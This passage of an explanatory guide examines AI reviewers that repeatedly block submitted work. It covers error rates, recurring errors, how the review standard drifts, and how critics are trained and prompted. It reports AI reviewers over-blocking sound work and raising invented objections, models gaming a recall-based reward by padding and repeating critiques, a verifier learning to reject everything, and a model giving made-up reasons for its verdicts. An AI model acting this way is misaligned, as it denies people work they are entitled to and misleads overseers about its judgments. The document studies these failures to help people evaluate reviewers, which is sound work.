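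The defect rate should come from work similar to the piece in dispute. If several rounds of repair have reduced that rate to 2%, about 74% of blocks are wrong, even though the reviewer is no worse than before. This assumes the reviewer's error rates are the same on repaired work. They may not be, since the remaining defects are likely to be subtle.

Discrimination, or *J*, combines the two error rates into one number:

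*J* = 1 − *a* − *f*

The term 1 − *a* is the share of defective work that the reviewer blocks, so *J* is the rate at which it blocks defective work minus the rate at which it blocks sound work. A reviewer that blocks everything catches every defect (perfect recall), but it blocks sound work just as often, so *J* is zero and its verdict carries no information about whether the work is defective. *J* is also zero for a reviewer that approves everything or decides by coin toss.

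The table gives the error rates from Mahmud's test for six of the models. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Reviewer | False approvals | False blocks | *J* | Wrong share of blocks if 10% of work is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.94 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0.87 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 | 73% |
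| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 | 83% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 90% |

The first two models in the table have almost the same *J*, but a block from Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than twice as likely to be wrong. *J* alone is therefore not enough, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates with it.

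*J* also helps estimate the defect rate, the number a principal is least likely to know. If the reviewer blocks a share *b* of ordinary submissions, then the defect rate is *d* = (*b* − *f*) ÷ *J*. At Farrag's corrected rates, a block rate of 15.2% implies a defect rate of about 10%. The estimate becomes unstable when *J* is low. If *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured block rate moves the estimated defect rate by ten points.

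### Known items for work that nobody can run

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a useful stand-in for safety arguments because neither can be run like code, so a reviewer has to follow the reasoning. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models and had experts with doctoral-level training label them. Because the first error in a proof is often harmless, the experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix.

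Here many models leaned towards approval. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, giving a *J* of 0.34. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%, giving a *J* of 0.52, and no model did noticeably better. These figures probably overstate the errors of current reviewers on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic checker was unsure, and the models are a generation old. Still, a principal can't assume that a reviewer that reports too many defects in code will also report too many in arguments.

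Defective safety arguments are fairly easy to make. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, built 34 faulty patches, each by deleting one essential piece from a correct patch. Someone could do the same to an accepted safety argument by deleting a necessary step or piece of evidence. Sound arguments are harder to obtain, because no test can certify that a safety argument has no gap. The best available label is agreement among several experts who judged the argument separately, so a false-block rate measured against that label is uncertain too.

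### What a repeated objection proves

A reviewer's errors recur on the same items, so it can wrongly block an item many times in a row, which would be very unlikely if its errors were independent from one attempt to the next. Farrag had second verdicts for 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 139 of them (83%) were rejections again. Independent errors would have produced only about 18 to 27 repeat rejections, depending on the prompt. Some of the programs were probably defective, since these labels predate the checks that exposed so many faults, and a correct rejection ought to recur. The true recurrence rate of errors may therefore be lower than 83%, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near the rate expected from independent errors.

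When a reviewer's errors tend to recur, a second block on the same unchanged work adds very little evidence that the first was correct. For example, if 35% of first blocks are wrong, wrong blocks recur 83% of the time, and correct ones almost always recur, then a second block lowers the chance that the reviewer is wrong only from 35% to about 31%. If the errors were independent, that chance would fall to about 3%.

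A change of verdict can be much more informative. Under the same assumptions, an approval on the second attempt raises the chance that the work is sound to about 90% if a correct block turns into an approval 1% of the time. That 1% rate suits short programs with fairly obvious bugs, but it suits difficult proofs badly because only some attempts may find the flaw. For that reason, Kong and colleagues built a checker that reviews each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every review. The deletion job received one approval and one block on the same version, so the sensible response is to test the objection in the block.

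Other repeat tests had similar results. Mahmud sampled each of three models five times, with a setting that makes answers more variable, and 93% to 94% of modules received five identical votes. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules. Taking the majority vote never improved accuracy. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model that sorted reports by whether they admitted to incomplete work gave the same verdict in all eight samples for 91.1% of 774 cases. As Zhu points out, such agreement measures only how much random sampling affects the verdict, not how accurate the verdict is.

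### Fresh context, another model and test results

A repeat test should begin in a new session so that the reviewer doesn't see its earlier verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) gives the model the same case twice with identical instructions and nothing carried over. Mahmud's results suggest that this matters, since models that gave their verdict before their reasoning seldom changed it, even when the reasoning contradicted it. But a new session won't correct a misreading that the model makes every time. Farrag's second verdicts also came from separate requests, and most of the rejections recurred.

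A different model adds somewhat more independence, but a group of models provides fewer independent votes than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. In general, *k* models are worth roughly *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

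Stronger models may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors correlated much less with those of small open models. Adding small models supplied more independent votes, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

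A second model is most useful for finding the items that need testing. In Mahmud's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. An engineer would have needed to simulate only the nine they disagreed on. Two weaker reviewers would agree on many more wrong answers.

Test results can change a reviewer's verdicts far more than another opinion does. Guo and colleagues gave six models 122 patches written by a coding agent. When given an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones, which is little better than guessing. It judged all 122 correctly when given the results of the official tests. Those same tests had been used to label the patches defective or acceptable, so this shows only that GPT-4.1 can use a decisive result when it has one.

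Tests that a model writes for the occasion are much weaker. Guo and colleagues kept such a test only if it failed on the code before the patch. When the test still failed afterwards, the patch was defective 82% of the time, and when it passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. About 74% of all the patches were defective, so neither result changed the probability of a defect much. The full system, which used these tests where it could and otherwise asked a small model, still rejected 66% of acceptable patches. The small model made 19 of the 21 false rejections, in cases where the automatic checks were inconclusive.

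## Compare the rounds to see whether the standard has changed

A principal can use error rates to judge how far to trust a reviewer in general, but not to work out why it accepted something in the first round and blocked it in the fourth. The reviewer may have missed a fault that was there from the start, a later repair may have introduced one, or the requirement may be new. To tell these apart, the principal needs a record of every objection from every round.

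### Keep a record of every objection

The record has one entry per objection. Each entry gives the place in the work, the requirement the reviewer cited, the round in which the reviewer first raised the objection, whether the matter was already present in the first version, and the objection's current state. An objection is new in the round when the reviewer first raises it, open while the fault remains, resolved when someone confirms that the author has fixed the fault, and reopened if the fault comes back. These four states come from a study of how well models follow defects through several rounds of code review, *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If a test disproves an objection, the entry should record that too.

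The principal should also record which reviewer, model and instructions produced each review. If a provider updates the model or a colleague edits the instructions between rounds, the standard can change without anyone intending it.

Running the objection's failing scenario on the first version as well is a safer way to tell whether a fault was there at the start. The fault is old if that version also fails, and a repair introduced it if that version passes. Comparing the text of the two versions isn't enough, because a line that nobody touched can fail after the code around it changes.

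The table applies this to the invented deletion job. Its last row extends the example by having the reviewer claim again, in round five, that the job deletes current invoices.

| Objection | Present in the first version? | Written requirement? | Earlier state | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2: the job empties the invoice archive | Yes | Yes | None | Late discovery |
| Round 3: the job spares a table of home addresses | No | Yes | None | Defect introduced by a repair |
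| Round 4: the job has no dry-run mode | Yes | No | None | New requirement applied to unchanged work |
| Round 5: the job deletes current invoices | Yes, until the first repair | Yes | Resolved | Repeated complaint about something fixed |

The author has to repair the archive and the address table, whoever is to blame for the delay. For the repeated complaint, an engineer reruns the earlier test on the current version and reopens the entry only if the test fails. Only the requirement for a dry-run mode is a changed standard.

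A vague requirement makes it hard to tell a late discovery from a changed standard. If the instructions said that the job must be "safe to run", the reviewer could cite that phrase for the dry-run mode, and the entry would look like a late discovery. The reviewer's decisions on other work can help distinguish the two. If it approved three other deletion jobs under the same phrase, and none had a dry-run mode, it is now reading the phrase more strictly. The privacy reviewer that joined in round six may never have changed its standard, even though its ban on account numbers is new to the author.

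### Don't leave the record to the reviewer

Language models are poor at keeping such a record themselves. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, MCR-Bench, with 2,269 review tasks from merged pull requests in five programming languages. The tasks have two to ten rounds, 3.8 on average. In each task, the author had changed the code in response to a human reviewer. A language model extracted the defects the reviewers had raised and assigned each a state in every round. Zheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which three runs of this step agreed. Two developers then checked every task, and a third helped settle disagreements.

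The seven models tested are older than today's best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at finding the defects, with an F1 of 0.55. Even when a model found the right defect, it often got the state wrong. Haiku got the state right 80% of the time, GPT-5.2 71% and Qwen3 Max 44%. In 38% of the state errors, the model called a resolved defect new, and in another 22% it called an open defect new. Both errors would look like new objections to an author, although the defect was old.

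Zheng and colleagues had four programmers sort the models' mistakes by cause. The largest group of false objections, 32.5%, repeated defects that the author had already fixed. Another 27.8% presented optional improvements or speculation as defects. Among the missed defects, the models stopped tracking 25.1% before anyone fixed them, mistook a partial fix for a complete one in 15.2%, and relied on the developer's word without checking the code in 6.5%. When an objection disappears from the reviews, its entry should stay open until a test shows that the fault is gone.

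Most models also scored lower in later rounds. Haiku's F1 fell from 0.65 in round two to 0.53 in round five and 0.29 in round ten. The sharp drop after round five is weak evidence because at most 15% of the tasks went beyond that round, and four of the seven models scored exactly 0.333 in round ten, which suggests that very few tasks lasted that long. Changes that need many rounds are probably also harder to review. The decline isn't inevitable, since GLM-4.7 stayed close to 0.5 through round nine.

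As in Qiu and Gill's test, even a correct objection counts as an error if no human reviewer had raised it, so some of what Zheng and colleagues counted as speculation may have been correct. This problem affects the finding about fixed defects less, because the developers could compare each complaint with the repair.

### Judge the first version again

The record shows the round in which an objection first appeared, but not why the reviewer didn't raise it sooner. To find out, the principal can submit the first and current versions separately, each in several new sessions without the dispute's history.

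If the late objection appears in some of the new reviews of the first version, the reviewer could have raised it at the start and probably missed it by chance. If it appears only in reviews of the current version, more obvious faults may have kept the reviewer from raising it in the first round, or a repair may have changed something relevant. If it appears in neither set, it probably came from the history of the dispute rather than from the work. If the model or its instructions have changed since round one, the principal should run the first version under both the old and new setups, if the old one is still available. Whatever the result, finding out whether the objection is correct still requires testing the work.

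Each version needs its own session. In *Judged in Company* (2026), Xie and Alanwar had five small open models judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into different batches. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and marking students' short answers, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. One correct answer passed when a model marked it alone but received only partial credit in two of three batches. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The batches held unrelated items, and commercial reviewers usually run on much larger models. Even so, if a prompt contains both the first and the sixth version, the verdict on one could easily depend on the other.

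Earlier verdicts in a conversation can also move the reviewer's threshold. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave twelve models the same items either in a clean conversation or after five to fifty earlier verdicts on other items. A history of mostly "no" answers made another "no" more likely, and mostly "yes" answers had the opposite effect. The average shift was about five percentage points. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the shift was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about. The effect was largest in code review, one of the three domains tested. Temkit could not parse 7% of the responses, and the effect nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them.

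Another experiment found a shift towards leniency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models check correct solutions to mathematics problems. When the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, the models' false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The models became more willing to approve solutions, but not detectably better at telling correct ones from faulty ones. Two other models, screened out because framing barely affected their false alarms, didn't become more lenient, and one became slightly stricter.

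Neither experiment followed one piece of work through successive repairs, so we can't use them to predict which way a particular dispute will shift the reviewer's judgment. But they are a good reason to repeat the review without the history before concluding that the standard has changed.

### Resubmit earlier work unchanged

The principal can also resubmit other work that the reviewer approved in the past, without changing it. If the reviewer now blocks it, the standard may have become stricter. But an inconsistent reviewer will reverse some approvals by chance, so a few new blocks are only weak evidence of a stricter standard.

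A fairer test is to resubmit a random sample of past submissions, including blocked ones in their original form, and count the reversals in both directions. If only chance causes the reversals, each item is as likely to go from approval to block as from block to approval, and the two counts should be roughly equal. Suppose a company resubmits 100 old changes, and 12 approvals become blocks while 2 blocks become approvals. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large in that direction less than 1% of the time, so the company could reasonably conclude that the reviewer has become stricter.

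A dispute about a single requirement can be settled with a much smaller sample. To test the dry-run requirement, the principal would resubmit the three deletion jobs that the reviewer approved without a dry-run mode. If the reviewer approves them again, it is not applying the requirement consistently even now.

### A second look produces new objections anyway

New objections to unchanged work don't always mean that the standard has changed, because a second review tends to produce some anyway. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 artefacts (ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

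Some artefacts were reviewed only once. In the main two-round setup, the reviewer asked questions after the first round, a separate session answered them in the role of the author, and another session then reviewed the artefact and could see the questions and answers. Nobody fixed anything between the rounds.

| Arrangement | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 |
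| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| Two rounds, the second with no information from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 |

The table gives averages per artefact and leaves out duplicate findings. In the arrangement with questions and answers, the second round added 0.37 true findings and 3.24 false ones, so about one new finding in ten was a planted error. For half the artefacts, the second round found no further planted errors.

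Song's main explanation is pressure to find something new. Once the obvious errors have been found, a reviewer that must look for more starts to report speculation. In one program, the first round found three planted errors and the second added seven findings. Only one of the seven was genuine, and the rest included matters of style and hypothetical edge cases. Instructions that demand a fixed number of faults would apply this pressure more directly.

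The bottom row of the table fits this explanation poorly, because the second reviewer there didn't know about the first round, yet this arrangement produced the most false findings. A simpler explanation is that every review contains some false objections, so two reviews contain more than one. Pressure may add to the total, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of repetition.

Song also found that the reviewer sometimes criticised the discussion about the work instead of the work. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings in round two criticised the author's answers, for example because a fix suggested in one answer used the wrong data type. That criticism may have been correct, but it did not identify a fault in the artefact. When Song told the reviewer not to criticise the answers, false findings in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artefact. This is one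 reason for the record to state where in the work each objection applies. The principal can set aside an objection that applies only to the author's reply, unless the reply reveals a fault in the work.

The experiment used one model and had one author. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and wording, so a real error that Song had not planted would count as false. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged all of them false, but the sample is small. With questions and answers, though, F1 fell for all three kinds of artefact, from 0.35 to 0.28 for programs, from 0.45 to 0.36 for documents and from 0.33 to 0.27 for scripts. Since the problem also appeared in documents, reviews of plans and safety arguments may well have it too.

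### People's standards also shift

A human reviewer can become stricter without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals each. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share fell to about 4%. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while the first group's standard stayed the same.

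Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. With the dots, it persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to stay consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. So a principal can't rely on asking a human reviewer to keep the same standard. But the students judged 96 proposals before the mix changed, far more than the handful of rounds in one dispute. The effect therefore seems more likely to change a reviewer's standard over months of steadily improving submissions than within a single dispute.

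Later work suggests that the effect depends on the setting. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) describe follow-up studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. In another study they describe, the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. FORRT nominates the 2018 experiments for a new replication on its *Prevalence-induced concept change* page.

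Research on medical images has long found the opposite, as *How one block of trials influences the next* explains. When signs of disease are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right.

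There is little sign of Levari's effect in machines. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network, much simpler than a language model, on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network then favoured the common category and recognised only 61% of the rare items. Temkit's language models also showed the opposite of Levari's effect: a run of approvals made another approval more likely. Levari's experiments are therefore a better guide to the people who oversee a dispute than to the AI reviewer.

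### When a new requirement is justified

Some requirements become clear only after people have seen the work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. The paper calls this criteria drift. Even a careful written standard will therefore probably leave something out. For example, a company may not think of a dry-run mode until somebody reads a job that can't undo its deletions.

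New evidence can justify a requirement too. An engineer might discover in round four that the nightly backup skips the invoice archive, so a mistaken deletion would be permanent. A repair can also make existing rules apply. The rules on personal data in logs applied only once the deletion job began to write a log.

A new requirement should have a reason that would hold even if this dispute had never happened. Whoever proposes it should name the harm it prevents, explain what people have learned since the first round or admit that they overlooked it earlier, and say what the author has to show to satisfy it. For example, "List every record that the job would delete, without deleting any" is specific enough for the author to build and the reviewer to check, whereas a reviewer could repeat "Make the job more robust" indefinitely because it doesn't specify what would be enough.

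The principal can then ask whether the requirement applies to similar work, including work already in use. If a missing dry-run mode is dangerous enough to block this job, the three deletion jobs that run without one need attention too. If nobody would consider changing those, the requirement may be only a preference. This test isn't conclusive, because changing a running system has its own risks, but the principal should be able to explain why the cases differ. If the principal adopts the requirement, it should go into the written standard with a date, so that the next author sees it before starting work.

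The same questions apply to safety arguments, but the answers are less certain. The principal has to read the first draft to check whether it contained the disputed step. Suppose the reviewer first objects in round four that a model could recognise a safety evaluation as a test. A new experiment in which similar models did so would justify raising the objection that late. A clearer draft may also expose a gap that vague wording had hidden. A late objection to a safety argument is therefore weaker evidence of a changed standard than a late objection to code.

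## Find out whether the reviewer is rewarded for finding faults

A reviewer may also raise a new objection in every round because its training or instructions reward it more for finding a fault than for finding none. Knowing this helps a principal predict which mistakes the reviewer will tend to make, but it doesn't show whether a particular objection is mistaken.

### How OpenAI trained a critic

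A critic model is a language model trained to write objections to other work. An early and well-documented example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-4 to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers notice mistakes in the code it writes. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then quotes passages of the answer and comments on them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it.

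Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated each critique overall and on whether it covered the serious problems, caught the inserted bug, and contained invented problems or nitpicks. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded good.

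McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rank the critiques. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Contractors agreed less about critiques of code without inserted bugs, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

This reward discouraged over-reporting, because the contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, concise and free of nitpicks. After reinforcement learning alone, the critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but it could also miss more of the bugs that people had caught earlier.

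The pressure to report more came from a search procedure that OpenAI added after training. For each piece of code, the procedure sampled 28 critiques, forcing the critic to quote passages and comment on them, and kept the one with the highest total:

*total* = *reward model's score* + *length modifier* × *number of quoted passages*

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. If a length modifier adds 0.1 for each quoted passage, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If it adds 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6, although the code and the critic are the same. At OpenAI's usual setting, the chosen critiques quoted four passages on average. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.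 A company that buys a reviewer may be getting one with a similar setting that someone else chose.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. The paper says this comparison was with human critiques, but OpenAI's own summary, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says it was with ChatGPT's.

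People also worked with the critic by editing its draft, often deleting some of its comments and less often adding their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and a second trainer preferred them more than 60% of the time. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than the critic's drafts, but more than the critiques people wrote alone. Some invented problems got past the human check, and OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing them.

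The critic could be valuable even when most of its reports weren't serious. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who could see the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked such answers down that far only 6% of the time. The critique may have swayed some contractors, but a principal who dismissed the critic because three quarters of its reports weren't serious would have missed many real faults.

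### A reward for matching more human objections

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two answers to a question, write a critique of both and choose the better one. The usual reward for this task depends only on the choice, and with two options a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%.

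To reward sound critiques as well, Wang and colleagues compared each one with a critique written by a person. They first used recall, the share of the person's points that also appear in the model's critique. On 49 labelled examples, the best version of this measure agreed with the labels 94% of the time, more than any alternative they tried. But it failed as a training reward because an extra point can raise recall and never lowers it, so the model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

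Wang and colleagues replaced recall with F1, which also counts precision, and compared only the core arguments, leaving out nitpicks. A critique now earned the extra reward only if its F1 was above 0.5 and the model had also chosen the right answer. In an invented case where the person made three points, the two measures rank a short and a long critique in opposite orders:

| Critique | Points made | Points that match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
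|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Long | 12 | 3 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |

In longer training runs, the model also learned to raise its reward by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long and its choices got worse, so Wang and colleagues told the model that scored the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

They give no counts for either episode, and their models were comparing answers rather than blocking work. The size of the effect in a code reviewer is therefore unknown. But the same incentive can arise without any training. If a company tries ten review prompts and keeps the one that catches the most known bugs, without counting false objections, it will tend to pick the prompt that produces the most objections.

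### Training data with too many faults

A reward for correct verdicts can also lead a reviewer to over-report faults if most of the training examples are faulty. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right. It wrote an analysis ending in "True" or "False", and the reward depended only on whether that last word was correct. In one run, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly moved towards calling every solution false.

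Blanket rejection paid because it was right 75% of the time and required no mathematics. More generally, if *d* is the defect rate in the training data, rejecting everything earns an average reward of *d*. A verifier that judges each solution, with a false-approval rate *a* and a false-block rate *f*, earns:

*d*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

Judging each solution therefore earns the verifier more reward than rejecting everything only if (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) is greater than *da*. When 75% of the solutions are wrong, 1 − *f* has to be more than three times *a*, so a verifier that approves 30% of the wrong solutions would have to accept more than 90% of the right ones.

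Yang and colleagues corrected this by sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. With *d* at one half, judging earns more reward than blanket rejection whenever 1 − *f* is greater than *a*, that is, whenever discrimination (*J*) is above zero. A verifier that can tell right from wrong at all then earns more by judging. Yang and colleagues report that the change solved the problem and that the verifier's accuracy then rose gradually during training. Their models were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), and a stronger model might have been less prone to blanket rejection.

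Most of the code used to train CriticGPT also contained bugs, yet CriticGPT became more conservative. This is probably because contractors read the whole critique and could mark it down for an invented problem, whereas Yang's reward depended only on the last word. *ReCrit* (2026) builds a similar penalty directly into the reward and makes it strongest for turning a correct solution into a wrong one.

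### Instructions that assume a fault

A prompt can create the same pressure in a model not trained as a critic. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a draft, name exactly three flaws in it, and then revise it. They fixed the number so that the model couldn't return an empty critique. GPT-5, acting as the judge, preferred the revision to the draft in all ten trials on a software project plan.

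Ten trials judged by the model that wrote the drafts are weak evidence, but the method is reasonable for drafting because almost any project plan can be improved in three ways. Requiring three distinct objections would be a bad rule for a reviewer that can block work. If a change has one defect, at most one of the objections can identify a real defect, and if it has none, the reviewer isn't allowed to say so. An author who acts on the invented flaws may then damage sound work, as agents did in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026).

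Most prompts assume a fault less openly. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters by giving eight models the same code with different instructions. One instruction was to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and another was to "identify potential violations" of them. The code included 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets and 435 benign counterparts.

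On average, the models flagged 19.6 percentage points more of the vulnerable snippets and 18.3 points more of the benign ones when the instruction asked for violations than when it asked them to verify the code. For GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false alarms rose by more than correct detections. Most of the difference in detection came from the request for violations, which raised detection by 16.1 points compared with a neutral instruction to say whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The request to verify lowered it by 3.5 points.

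Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. Across this and their other changes of context, such as who wrote the code or how an earlier scan had turned out, detections and false alarms rose and fell almost one for one. An equal rise in both leaves *J* unchanged, so the reviewer blocks more without telling sound work from defective work any better. But precision stayed near 50% on a set that was half vulnerable, so these models could barely tell vulnerable code from sound code to begin with. Any instruction that makes such a model raise more alarms will add them about equally to both kinds of code. A reviewer that discriminates better could gain more from a strict prompt than it loses.

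A reviewer may correctly change its verdict but give a made-up reason. Telling GPT-5.2 that a principal security engineer had written the code unexpectedly made it more likely to call the code vulnerable. It switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine snippets that were vulnerable, but its explanation identified the actual flaw in only two. Two other explanations were partly right, and five were clearly wrong.

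Asking for an explanation and a fix is a milder version of the same pressure. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) attributes the false rejections mainly to the request for a fix, arguing that a model that has to patch the code starts to assume something is wrong with it. It proposes two prompts that don't ask for a fix. One has the model list what the requirement demands and then check the code against each item.

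Farrag's results suggest that asking for a fix is only part of the cause. On the audited programs, asking for an explanation raised false blocks by 3.4 percentage points, and asking for a fix as well added another 1.9. In 2,537 paired reviews of programs labelled correct, 158 verdicts changed from approval to rejection when the prompt asked for both an explanation and a fix, and 22 changed the other way. Some of those programs later proved defective, so part of the extra strictness was useful. On MBPP, where Jin and Chen found a steep rise in GPT-4o's false blocks, asking for an explanation also cut its approvals of faulty programs from 19 to none.

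### Read the reward and the instructions

The principal should check whether the instructions set a fixed or minimum number of faults or ask a question that assumes there is one ("What is wrong with this change?"), and whether the review form can be submitted with the defect field empty. If the reviewer has to justify an approval but not a block, blocking is easier. The principal can also ask the provider what share of the training examples were defective, whether the reward counts the faults found, and whether it penalizes false objections.

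A quota would explain why the reviewer objects in every round, but a principal can't tell from it which objections are false. In the invented deletion job, the reviewer raised one objection in each of the first five rounds, as it might if it had been told to report at least one problem. But the first three objections were correct. A principal who found such an instruction after round two and dismissed the reviewer would have lost the archived invoices.

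A reviewer can also over-report when its instructions don't encourage it. The pressure on Yang's verifier to reject everything came from the mix of training examples, not from the prompt. If the provider won't describe the training, the principal can still test for its effects.

### Give the reviewer permission to find nothing

The principal can resubmit the same version with one sentence added to the reviewer's instructions: "If the work meets every written requirement, say so and approve it." Any quota for faults has to be removed because it would contradict the new sentence, but everything else should stay the same. The principal needs to try each wording in several new sessions.

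The added sentence is better without any mention of the harm false alarms cause. When Shahriar and colleagues also told the models that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays, detection of vulnerable code fell by an average of 25.4 percentage points compared with the neutral instruction. A warning about the damage from a missed vulnerability hardly changed detection.

If the objection disappears, the reviewer probably raised it because of the pressure to report something. It could still be correct, especially if the fault is subtle. In Shahriar's test, the request for violations raised detection by 11.2 points for vulnerabilities that take reasoning to find, but by only 4.2 points for those with an obvious pattern. If the objection remains, the quota didn't cause it, but the reviewer may be misreading a requirement the same way each time. Either way, somebody has to test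 the objection.

Testing both wordings on items already known to be defective or sound shows whether the permission improves the reviewer's judgment or only makes it block less. Suppose that, under the old wording, a reviewer blocks 19 of 20 defective items and 18 of 20 sound ones, so *J* is 0.05. If it blocks 17 defective items and 3 sound ones under the new wording, *J* rises to 0.70, and the old wording was causing most of the false blocks. If it instead blocks 11 defective items and 10 sound ones, *J* is still 0.05, and the reviewer can't tell defective items from sound ones under either wording.

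### Remove known defects and count the objections

An engineer can take a piece of work with four known defects, make versions with three, two, one and none, and submit each version in a new session. The number of objections should fall as defects are removed. A reviewer that finds 90% of the defects and adds one false objection per review would average 4.6 objections on the original and 1.0 on the version with no defects. A reviewer with a quota of three would still raise three objections on the version with no defects.

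The version with no known defects is the most informative. If the number of objections stays the same across the worse versions, the reviewer may just be listing its three most serious objections and stopping. Many objections to the version with no known defects suggest over-reporting, but they need testing too, because that version may contain defects nobody knew about. It also helps to check which objections disappear. If the count falls but the objection to a repaired defect remains, the reviewer isn't responding to the repair.

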